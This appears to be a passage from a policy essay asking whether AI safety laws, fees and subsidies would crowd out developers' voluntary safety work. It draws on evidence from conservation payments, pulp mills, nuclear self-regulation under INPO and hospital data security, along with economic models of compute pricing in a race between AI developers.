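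Governments and charities in many countries pay landowners to protect forests or water, through schemes called payments for ecosystem services. Rode, Gómez-Baggethun and Krause (2015), in *Motivation crowding by economic incentives in conservation policy*, reviewed 18 empirical studies and found cases of both crowding out and crowding in. Many of the studies did not measure people's motivation before the payments, so the reviewers could not say how common either effect was. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, still describe the earlier evidence as mixed, and say crowding out would do the most harm when payments end.

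Two field studies measured how payments affected land use. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran et al., 2017) reports a randomised trial in 121 Ugandan villages. Over two years, tree cover shrank by 4.2 percent where forest owners could earn money for leaving trees standing and by 9.1 percent elsewhere. *Evaluation of the Permanence of Land Use Change* (Pagiola, Honey-Rosés and Freire-González, 2016) reports that farmers in Quindío, Colombia, had kept most of their land use changes four years after a payment scheme ended. The scheme had paid them to plant trees on pasture, which can be profitable once the trees are established. Subsidies that cover the cost of starting something useful, such as building AI testing tools, may therefore have more lasting effects than payments for holding off on something, such as releasing a model.

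In *Material Interests, Moral Reputation, and Crowding Out Species Protection on Private Land*, Banerjee and Shogren (2012) apply the reputation theory to a theoretical model of landowners. Some of them protect a rare species partly to be seen as good stewards, and compensation can weaken that motive. Lueck and Michael (2003) studied landowners' response to regulation in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*. American law restricts logging where the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, lives in old pines. Using data on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, they found that owners near known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, before the birds could move in. The law had made habitat expensive to have, so these owners had a financial reason to destroy it whether or not they felt insulted by the regulation.

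An AI law could create the same incentive if its duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous capability. A company that used to look for such capabilities out of curiosity or concern would then have a reason to look less hard. Requiring every developer above a certain size to test for them, whatever it expects to find, would remove that reason.

### What separates the cases

| Intervention | Strength | While it lasted | Afterwards |
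|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards for blood donors | $5 to $15 | More donations, some from other drives | No lasting change |
| Swedish vaccine payment | $24 | Vaccination up 4.2 points | No fall in later doses |
| Colombian firewood rule | 1 in 16 chance of inspection | Brief improvement, then decline | Not measured |
| Small fine in a later Colombian game | Low | Villagers took less | Not measured |
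| Swiss compensation offer | $2,200 to $6,500 a year, hypothetical | Acceptance fell by half | Not measured |
| Payments to farmers in Quindío | Enough to change land use | More trees on pasture | Most changes lasted four years |

Strong enforcement is the most reliable way to avoid a bad result. *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) pooled 130 results from 40 papers, with 10,289 participants, on what happens when someone outside a dispute punishes selfishness, rewards kindness or compensates a victim. People behaved better on average, and the improvement was larger when the intervention was more severe and more likely. The small fine in Colombia shows that weak enforcement can succeed, but a legislature that relies on it needs the regulated companies to view the penalty favourably.

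The size of a payment matters less consistently. Larger gift cards drew more blood donations, and the sofa experiment suggests that a token payment can be worse than none. In Wolfenschiessen, tripling the payment made no difference. A plausible reason is that giving blood or getting vaccinated takes an hour, while hosting the waste store meant accepting a danger to one's family for decades. People may refuse to discuss a price for something they see as a matter of duty or safety. AI researchers who see catastrophic risk that way might do the same if a government offered their employer a tax credit for each test.

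The evidence is mixed on whether it matters who imposes the rule. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference based on who intervened. But in the experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed, penalties sometimes crowded in goodwill when group members spent their own money to fine free-riders. People are unlikely to suspect greed when the peer fining them loses money by doing so. The same reasoning supports an industry body in which developers help pay for checks on one another, provided they don't use it to go easy on each other.

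Rules that seem arbitrary can anger employees even when the employer is entitled to make them. In December 2001, Boston's fire department ended unlimited paid sick leave and began docking pay for sick days beyond 15 a year. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before. After the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, annual sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. The firefighters were apparently angry, but they may also have seen the 15 days as an allowance to use up. Developers could similarly see a minimum safety requirement as the amount of testing that the government considers enough.

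Whether a study finds crowding out may depend partly on how long it follows people. Deci and his colleagues found that rewards reduced interest in experiments that measured it just after the reward stopped, often within the same session. The studies of blood donation and vaccination followed people for longer and found no harm. The difference may come from the task, since solving puzzles is fun and vaccination is not, but it may also mean that some crowding out is a brief disappointment that fades. The day-care parents in Haifa were still late four weeks after the fine ended, so crowding out does not always fade within weeks.

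### From villagers to frontier developers

Hardly any of these studies observed an organisation deciding how to spend its own money. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention two that came close, both about hospitals. In Norway, the government introduced fines to shorten hospital stays, but stays became longer. In England, a policy that appealed to hospital managers' shame and pride had much better results. These are hints that organisations can react like people, but public hospitals have no shareholders and face much less competition than AI developers.

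The studies also deal with frequent, visible acts. A researcher can count late parents, pints of blood or loads of firewood every week and soon notice if a policy makes things worse. Severe AI accidents are rare, so a policy could double the risk without anyone being able to tell. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance of a severe accident in a year, and a badly designed law raises it to 2 percent. The chance of ten years with no accident is about 61 percent without the law and 36 percent with it, so a decade without an accident would be only weak evidence that the law had not raised the risk.

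Regulators would instead have to track safety effort, such as how many people and how much compute each developer assigns to safety work that no law requires. They would need figures from before the law, which Rode and his colleagues found missing from many conservation studies. Developers may also misreport these figures. A company that expects the legislature to base the legal minimum on current practice has a reason to understate what it already does, and one that hopes to avoid a law has a reason to exaggerate.

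## How regulated companies respond

Unlike a villager, who can decide alone how much firewood to gather, a company decides through budgets, job descriptions and arguments between departments, so its response to a law can differ from that of the people who work there. Studies of paper mills, nuclear power stations and hospitals have followed organisations subject to actual regulation, and their results are mostly more favourable to regulation than those of the laboratory games.

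### Whose motivation it is

Only people can care about safety for its own sake, and their motivation changes what a company does only if they control enough of its money and time.

de Bettignies and Robinson place the motive in the staff. In their economic model, socially responsible employees value the chance to correct a social ill at work, and their employer captures part of that value. Wages are one way to do it. If a researcher could earn 100 elsewhere but will accept 90 from a company that gives her time for safety work, and the work costs the company 6, the company gains 4 by letting her do it. Its owners need not care about safety at all.

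An employee who accepts lower pay to do safety work would have no reason to do so if a law required the same work everywhere, because she could then do it for any employer at full pay. The company could still hire people like her for less, but only by offering safety work that the law did not require, such as open-ended research. The law might therefore move voluntary effort to a new area instead of ending it. De Bettignies and Robinson also describe a less attractive possibility, in which a company lobbies for inefficient rules because bad regulation leaves its employees more good to do.

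From the late 1990s, American utilities whose prices the government controlled transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets and so had a stronger profit motive. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, found that unplanned changes in power at these reactors fell by 17 percent relative to reactors that the utilities kept, fires by 46 percent and serious enforcement actions by 35 percent. Critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The estimates are imprecise, but they make even a moderate increase in such events unlikely.

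Hausman's explanation is that electricity sells for much more than it costs a nuclear plant to produce, so an unsafe event that stops a reactor is very expensive. The old utilities may have passed some of that loss on to customers. The study does not prove that profit alone would keep a reactor safe, because every reactor still needed a federal licence and nobody can observe the risk of a meltdown directly. AI developers have a weaker form of this incentive, since an unsafe model can keep earning money.

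### Why companies do more than the law requires

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2005) studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, by the same researchers, reports that stricter rules and growing political pressure had brought large improvements over 30 years. Many mills did more than the rules required, and the gap between the best and worst mills had narrowed. The remaining differences had more to do with local pressure and managers' attitudes than with the regulations each mill faced.

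Part of the extra effort is a margin for error. Suppose a permit allows a mill to discharge 10 units of a pollutant a day, and the daily amount varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A mill that averages 10 will break the limit on about half of all days. To break it only once in a thousand days, it has to average about 6.9. If the regulator lowers the limit to 8, the average has to fall to about 4.9. The mill keeps a margin of 3.1 in both cases, and would have no reason to keep it without a limit.

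A large margin is poor evidence that a company cares, because the company may need it to avoid accidental violations. A better-run mill whose discharge varied half as much could average about 8.5 without breaking the original limit any more often. Similarly, an AI developer with unreliable safety tests would want to stay far from any legal threshold, and could move closer as the tests improved.

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, emphasise a second influence, a company's "social licence", which is the set of demands that neighbours, campaigners and customers make of it, whether or not the law backs them. A mill that ignores complaints about its smell may damage its reputation, and its neighbours can press the authorities to inspect it more often or tighten its permit. Doing more than the law requires can therefore protect a mill from the regulator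 as well as from its neighbours.

Social pressure depends on people being able to identify the company responsible. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) found that social pressure was much less effective for trucking companies than for pulp mills. This is probably because a pulp mill's neighbours know where the smell comes from, while few people could name the owner of a passing lorry. AI developers are well known, but outsiders may struggle to trace a particular harm to a particular model.

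A new law can strengthen or weaken companies' reasons for exceeding the legal minimum. Fear of lawsuits will fade if courts accept compliance as a defence, and grow if breaking the law makes a company easier to sue. Neighbours may complain less if they assume that an inspector is protecting them. Companies should still leave a margin for error as long as the regulator punishes breaches.

### Investment to head off a law

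Some companies do more than the law requires because they hope to prevent a stricter one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a contest between companies and the public. In outline, it runs in this order:

1. Companies decide how far to cut their pollution voluntarily.
2. The public decides whether to pay the cost of campaigning for a law.
3. If the public campaigns, the government sets a required cut.

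Companies can prevent a campaign for regulation by satisfying the public enough that a law is no longer worth the trouble. Maxwell and colleagues contrast this with ordinary competition, in which a business deters a rival by making the rival's prospects worse.

An invented example shows how much companies would have to do. Let the public's benefit from a cut of x units be 20x − x², and suppose that a law would require a cut of 8, worth 96. If campaigning costs K, the public will not bother as long as

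20x − x² ≥ 96 − K

The smallest voluntary cut that satisfies this condition depends on K.

| Cost of campaigning (K) | 96 | 32 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cut that heads off the law | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If campaigning for a law costs the public 12, companies voluntarily cut pollution by 6 units to avoid a law that would require them to cut 8. The public gets a benefit of 84, the same as if it had paid for a campaign and won. The companies are better off than under the law, and the public is much better off than if it had posed no threat. As campaigning becomes easier, companies have to cut more to head off the law, until doing so costs them as much as obeying it.

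To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues examined American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, reasoning that existing members can organise a campaign more easily. Companies reduced their releases more where membership had grown. This fits the model, but members are also neighbours, customers and employees, so the companies may have been responding to local pressure rather than the prospect of a law. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions another possibility, that pollution is a sign of wasteful production and cutting it saves money.

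People may also settle for less than the model predicts. In the experiments described in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. An AI developer trying to avoid a law would therefore gain more from a promise its competitors also signed than from a stronger promise of its own.

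A voluntary programme can fail once the threat of regulation recedes. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked for lessons in other industries after the 2010 spill, cites the case of coal ash, a toxic residue from power stations. Electricity companies opposed regulation and offered a voluntary action plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008, an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The example does not prove that a law would have prevented the collapse, but without one it is unclear who would have inspected the dam.

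The model predicts that once a law passes, companies will stop doing whatever they did only to prevent it. In the example, voluntary cuts in pollution would fall from 6 to zero, but total cuts would rise from 6 to 8 because the law requires 8. If the law required only 5 and nobody expected a stricter one later, total cuts would fall from 6 to 5, even though people cared about pollution as much as before.

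Campaigners who have won a weak law may still push for a stricter one, however. They already have members, lawyers and friends in the legislature, so the next campaign could cost them less. If its cost fell from 12 to 5, companies would have to cut pollution by 7 to prevent a stricter law, 2 more than the weak law required. A legislature could preserve some of companies' incentive to exceed the minimum by announcing when it will review it.

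### Nuclear power's second inspector

Nuclear power is the closest existing parallel to a licensed AI industry. A company needs federal permission to run a reactor, and serious accidents are rare but could be catastrophic. In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, reported that October that the industry and its regulator had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. The rules were so complicated that complying with them took immense effort, which could draw attention away from safety.

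This finding concerns companies' attention and does not show that licensing made them less willing to invest in safety voluntarily. American power reactors had needed a licence from the start, so the Kemeny Commission had no earlier period of voluntary effort to compare. The commission wanted the regulator to set strict standards and the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well.

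The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. By the end of 1980, every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. According to the National Commission's description of INPO in about 2010, teams of around 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of a typical team were INPO's own inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on their conclusions.

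INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking. Its inspectors look at how people work, including how operators handle a simulated emergency. It also hires inspectors with the same skills as the people they inspect and pays them industry salaries, which a government agency can rarely afford.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads out every grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. Companies get less credit for good conduct when the law sets a minimum, and the grades restore some of that credit among the people whose opinion these executives probably value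 most.

The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums for sites that INPO rates highly, and its board would quickly consider ending cover for a utility that left INPO, so membership is voluntary only in a narrow sense. Utilities pay for INPO according to the number of reactors they own. If these payments covered INPO's whole $99 million budget in 2010, they averaged just under $1 million per reactor. The fee does not depend on how safely a utility runs its plants, so utilities are unlikely to see it as a price for unsafe conduct.

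INPO, an industry body, also relies on the power of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. More inspections, meetings and letters did not satisfy INPO. It explained the problem to the NRC, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan to restart, and several top executives lost their jobs.

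### Did the reactors become safer?

*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) measured the change at 47 nuclear plants between 1976 and 1991 by counting unplanned shutdowns. Most of these shutdowns begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram strains equipment and gives safety systems another chance to fail, so frequent scrams make a serious accident more likely.

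Simple counts of shutdowns per year would mislead, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident, and a plant that is not running cannot shut down. The risk also changes during a run, as it is high just after a restart and rises again after a long period of operation. The researchers therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk that a running plant will shut down at a given moment:

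risk after t days = baseline risk after t days × exp(plant's effect in that period + effects of recent maintenance and other factors)

If a plant's effect falls by 0.7 from one period to the next, its risk roughly halves, since exp(−0.7) is about 0.5.

The risk of shutdowns fell substantially, mostly after 1985. The plants most prone to shutdowns before the accident improved the most, while most of the others had no significant reduction. A regulator should want this pattern when the overall danger depends on the worst performers. The average time between outages, planned or unplanned, grew from 26 days in 1976–1979 to 53 days in 1986–1991.

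David and colleagues cannot say how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC increased its own inspections in the same years and kept several plants shut for long periods. The accident also frightened the industry, which might have improved even without INPO. Whatever the cause, companies under a stricter licensing authority also spent much more on training. Between 1979 and 1989, the number of training staff grew eightfold while the number of operating plants grew by two thirds. Some of this growth was a response to NRC directives rather than voluntary, but it is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest in safety.

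In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers self-regulation in the nuclear industry a surprising success. One reason, reflected in the book's title, is that one more accident anywhere could have ruined every utility, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. But the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for inspecting some plants too gently, and asks whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO keeps its grades from the public, which encourages frankness but makes it hard for outsiders to judge its work.

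James Ellis, a former head of INPO, asked why the model can't be replicated in the subtitle of his 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. The National Commission thought oil companies could copy much of it but expected several obstacles. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs. Oil companies drill in new places with changing technology, worry about revealing secrets to competitors and fear that joint safety work could break antitrust law. AI developers are more like oil companies in all these respects. For example, sharing its best safety method may expose how a developer trains its models, while a reactor operator loses little by telling another how to maintain a pump.

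### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

Industry inspectors do much worse without the support of a regulator. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices, the agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and closed it. The National Commission uses this case to argue that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

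Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which companies keep their promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had made such a promise. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

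The result for close monitoring is the opposite of what a simple theory of control aversion would predict. One explanation is that a manager who wants to keep a promise can get the money more easily when an inspector might visit, and worries less about being undercut when competitors are inspected too. The result for threats fits the theory better, but it could also arise because regulators tend to threaten companies they have already caught breaking rules, and these companies may be worse at keeping promises.

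Peer pressure within an industry can partly substitute for regulation. The chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, after a leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association can expel members that break its code, but informal pressure from the executives of leading companies has mattered more, according to an analysis that the National Commission quotes.

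### Voluntary and required security in hospitals

The most direct comparison of voluntary and required investment comes from information security in American health care. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) followed 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, only some of which were under legal pressure to invest. They distinguished proactive investments, made before a breach, from reactive ones, made afterwards. Like the nuclear study, theirs used a Cox model, in this case to estimate the risk of a security failure.

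Kwon and Johnson found that organisations that invested proactively had fewer failures and got more for their money than those that invested reactively. But proactive investment had a smaller effect under external pressure, and they conclude that voluntary investments work better than involuntary ones.

A law that requires hospitals to invest in data security can prevent more breaches even if it makes each investment less effective. In an invented example, each of 100 hospitals has a 10 percent chance of a breach in a year, a voluntary investment cuts this risk by 39 percent, and a required one cuts it by 26 percent. If 40 hospitals invest by choice, the expected number of breaches is 8.4 a year. If a law makes all 100 invest, and even the 40 willing ones get only the smaller benefit, the number falls to 7.4.

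The comparison also has a selection problem. A hospital that buys a security system voluntarily probably expects to benefit from it and has staff who can run it. A legal requirement extends to hospitals that had held back, perhaps for good reasons, so the average required investment would do less even if nobody's motivation changed. Laws that require disclosure of breaches may also increase the number reported, which would make security look worse where they apply.

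Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) offer another explanation for weak results. They also studied American hospitals, and distinguished those that make security measures part of their daily work (substantive adopters) from those that adopt them to meet outside expectations (symbolic adopters). Security investments did less to prevent breaches at the symbolic adopters. For example, such a hospital might buy a monitoring system to satisfy an auditor and never assign anyone to read its alerts. However, the researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from characteristics such as size and age, rather than by observing their motives.

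A later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), looked at a government programme that paid hospitals to use electronic records and asked them to attest that they met standards, including security standards. It found that attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation made no difference to deliberate breaches by staff. A hospital can install a better firewall before a deadline, but training staff to handle records carefully takes longer, and attestation is unlikely to stop an employee who wants to steal them.

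### Lost motivation or lost attention

None of these studies clearly shows a company losing motivation because of a rule. Showing this would require evidence that people neglected work the rule never covered, or did not resume voluntary work after the rule ended. The 2014 hospital study comes closest, but it measured breaches, not motivation, and selection or symbolic adoption could explain its result.

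There is better evidence that rules can shift attention towards paperwork. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, saw this in the nuclear industry, where engineers had strong reasons to fear an accident. Its conclusion rests on that one accident, and investigators who know the outcome can easily exaggerate the causes they identify. Still, the hospital research suggests something similar in a very different setting, and the explanation doesn't depend on anyone feeling insulted by the law.

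The mills and the nuclear reactors support a more optimistic view. Rules grew stricter in both industries, and companies did more, often beyond what the law required. But these companies also faced other pressures to do more. The mills had angry neighbours, and the utilities had insurers, inspectors from other utilities and the memory of Three Mile Island. A regulator should not expect the same response from companies that face a strict law but few other pressures.

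When a developer does little voluntary safety work, reporting duties may be taking up its staff's attention, or it may want to do no more than the law requires. The first problem is easier to fix, so it is worth finding out which one a regulator faces. There are too few frontier developers for a proper trial, but a regulator could suspend one reporting duty for a year and ask what the staff who used to write the reports did instead. If they spent the time on tests of their own, reporting had been the obstacle, but if they moved to other projects, the developer may have wanted only to comply with the law.

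## Compute fees and safety spending in an AI race

A fee on compute can change how much safety work a developer does even if its staff care about safety as much as before. Safety tests run on the same kind of chips as training, so the fee makes them more expensive. It also makes more capable models more expensive to build, for both the developer and its competitors. If they all build less capable models, each has less danger to guard against. Whether the models end up safer depends on which effect is larger.

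### A race with a shared disaster

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete for a single prize, whereas the companies in the supply-chain model of Laufer and colleagues share their revenue. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), which produce

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α / p^θ

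Here p is the model's performance, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double the result. A and B are constants that measure how productive the developer is.

The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work. θ could be close to zero or even negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which few customers will buy unless it is safe.

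A developer's chance of winning the prize, q, is its share of total performance, so one with a performance of 3 beats a rival with a performance of 1 three times in four. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each may also suffer a loss, d. A developer's expected payoff is

σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(X_s + X_p)

where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster. If two developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding one, σ is 64 percent. Compute spent on performance wins a developer a larger share of the prize, but its rival bears part of the added risk. Each therefore takes more risk than the two would choose together.

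### When expensive compute makes models safer

Putting the first production function into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

A higher price leads developers to buy less, so c is below 1. The odds then rise if the exponent is negative, that is, if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues' first claim is therefore that, with identical developers, a higher compute price raises safety only if θ exceeds α/β. They tested this by solving the full model numerically for many settings, because it is too complicated to solve by algebra.

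Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Two developers each start with an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and then each halves both uses of compute.

| After halving both uses | Odds of safety | Chance of no disaster from one developer | Chance of no disaster from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 3.36 | 77% | 59% |
| θ = 1 | 4.00 | 80% | 64% |
| θ = 1.5 | 4.76 | 83% | 68% |

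The developers do half as much safety work in all three cases. With a θ of 1.5, they still end up safer because their models are also less capable. A fall in safety investment therefore does not by itself show that safety has fallen.

Real developers would not cut both uses by exactly half. If the price of compute doubles and developers lose only the prize in a disaster, solving the model gives 81 percent for a θ of 1.5 and 78 percent for a θ of 0.5. These changes are smaller than in the table because developers partly offset them, shifting some compute from safety to performance when models become safer and from performance to safety when models become more dangerous.

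Compute for safety still falls by about half in both cases, but developers spend almost the same amount on it because each unit costs twice as much. A regulator that tracked safety budgets in dollars would therefore miss the fall, while one that tracked chips would notice it and might wrongly conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

The model depends on θ, which Jensen and colleagues do not estimate. They cite a finding that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, which hints at a low θ for everyday misbehaviour. A higher value seems more plausible for dangers that come from capability. A developer has little to prevent if its language model is too weak to help anyone make a pathogen, but a very capable model needs safeguards that hold up against determined users.

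The dividing line also depends on α, which is small if safety work relies more on researchers' time than on chips. A smaller α makes a fee more likely to help. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.5, a θ above 0.4 is enough for a fee to help. Developers could estimate α and β by doubling the compute for safety work on one model, then repeating the work on a larger model. The results would be more useful to a regulator than a survey of developers' opinions of the fee.

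### Charging for performance alone

A fee could exempt compute used for safety, or a government could subsidise that compute and charge nothing for the rest. Solving the same two-developer example for each policy gives these chances that one developer avoids a disaster, compared with 80 percent at the start:

| Policy | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of all compute doubles | 78% | 81% |
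| Price doubles for performance only | 82% | 83% |
| Price halves for safety only | 84% | 82% |

A targeted fee or subsidy raises safety whether θ is above or below 1, so the regulator no longer has to know which is the case. The subsidy also makes developers compete harder, because they are more likely to collect the prize. With a θ of 1.5, the subsidy leads them to use 87 percent more compute for safety and 24 percent more for performance.

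But a targeted policy works only if someone can tell safety research from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that this is harder than telling whether a job is training a model or serving customers, which cloud providers can see. Anthropic used its staff's best-effort labels for a single week to estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. If the fee depended on these labels, staff would have a reason to label borderline projects as safety research.

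A charge on all compute avoids that problem but has others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a broad definition of AI could tax activities unrelated to the harm, while a narrow one would encourage avoidance. Companies could also move data centres or training to countries with lower taxes, and well-funded developers could lobby for a weaker charge. Moving training abroad does not make a developer less capable, so the fee would lose the main way it might improve safety.

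### Flat fees

As in the reputation model, a flat fee is a constant in the developer's payoff, so it does not change how much compute the developer should buy or how to divide it. In the example where θ is 1.5, each developer expects to keep about a quarter of the prize's value after paying for its compute. A flat fee below that amount leaves its safety work unchanged, while a higher fee would drive it out of the race.

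Jensen and colleagues leave entry and exit out of their model, so it cannot show what would happen if a fee drove some developers out. The remaining developers might feel less pressure to cut corners, which is also an argument for licences that limit the number of competitors. They also assume that developers can always pay for compute that is worth buying. A start-up that has raised a fixed sum from investors might have to take the fee out of its budget for safety testing. A flat fee too small to affect a large developer could therefore reduce safety work at a small one.

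The government could spend the fee revenue on safety. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips most used for AI, should fund safety research. Under a flat fee, that spending would add to developers' own safety work unless they cut back because the government was doing some of it. Contributors to a public good tend to cut back when others contribute more.

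### Helping the more careful developer

A government might make compute cheaper for the developer it trusts most instead of charging everyone. A fee with an exemption for that developer does the same thing, because the exempt developer pays less than its rival.

Jensen and colleagues explain how cheaper compute can raise the risk of disaster when one developer is more careful because it would lose more in a disaster. The careful developer can use the extra compute to improve both performance and safety. Its rival, now behind in the race, moves compute from safety to performance to keep up. Suppose the careful developer's chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90 to 92 percent, while its rival's falls from 80 to 76 percent. The chance that neither causes a disaster then falls from 72 to 70 percent.

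In many of their examples, helping the less careful developer works better. That developer gains a lead and can compete less aggressively, while the careful one does not cut its safety work much to catch up. Such help would be hard to defend to voters, and it would reward carelessness if developers expected it.

A developer may also be careful because it believes safety is difficult to achieve. Subsidising this developer is the better choice if its rival thinks safety is almost effortless, but only if the winner of the race is the only one that can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that the subsidy often reduces safety if the favoured developer is only somewhat more cautious than its rival. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language account of the model, calls the right choice unclear in such cases.

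A very large subsidy to one developer avoids the problem because its rival can no longer realistically win. The favoured developer then has little reason to race and can use its cheap compute for safety. As its price of compute approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent. This result assumes that developers care only about winning. If a better model earns more money even without a rival, the winner still has a reason to improve performance.

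By the same logic, exempting small developers from a compute fee could reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues find that when better performance makes safety much harder, cheap compute does more harm if it goes to the less productive developer, because it narrows the gap between the two developers and intensifies the race. In their example, the safest policy is to subsidise neither.

### Penalties for broken promises

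A government can also punish unsafe work directly, but it may not know when the work is unsafe enough to deserve punishment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers that choose between working safely and cutting corners. Safe work costs more, and a developer that cuts corners moves faster by a factor of v. But if that developer wins, there is a probability R that a disaster destroys everything it gained.

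If the prize is large enough to make the other costs negligible, the payoffs are simple. Count the value that each of two safe developers earns per unit of time as 1:

- If both cut corners, each earns v·(1 − R).
- If only one does, it wins the whole prize and earns 2v·(1 − R), while the safe one earns nothing.

Two developers are better off both being safe if v·(1 − R) is less than 1. But developers in the model copy whatever has worked well for others, so safe work spreads only if it earns more on average against safe and unsafe opponents. That requires v·(1 − R) to be less than 1/3, which is much harder to satisfy.

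With v at 1.5, these conditions produce three ranges of disaster risk. Below 33 percent, cutting corners spreads and leaves both developers better off. Above 78 percent, safe work spreads without any help. In between, cutting corners spreads even though both developers would be better off if both worked safely.

Punishing every developer that cuts corners can help in the middle range of risk. In the low-risk range, it discourages fast work that Han and colleagues regard as good for society, an effect they call over-regulation. The regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but it would need to know the risk in advance.

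Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to promise to work safely, and punishing only those that break the promise. Other developers or an institution can impose the punishment. In their simulations, this does not reduce fast work when the risk is low, and it increases safe work when the risk is moderate. The promises work at moderate risk because developers that keep them will cut corners against a rival that has not made one, so a developer gains no lead by refusing to promise. If punishment is weak or hurts the punisher too much, some developers make promises they do not intend to keep.

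This is a reason to support voluntary effort with the law instead of replacing it. But the low-risk range is much too wide for dangerous AI, because in the model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also caused harm to the public equal to ten times the value of the prize, cutting corners would be good for society only if the risk were below about 3 percent, instead of 33. A developer that refuses to promise may still go unpunished while imposing a large risk on everyone else.

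The promises are also agreements between only two developers. In an industry with five, four would have to decide whether to keep their promises if the fifth refused. Han and colleagues leave larger groups to later work.

### Who gives up the compute

If a law requires a developer to use more compute for safety, the developer has to take it from its customers or from capability research, because the law does not increase the supply of chips. Gan's paper on allocation compares these two options for one developer over an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. At the start, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

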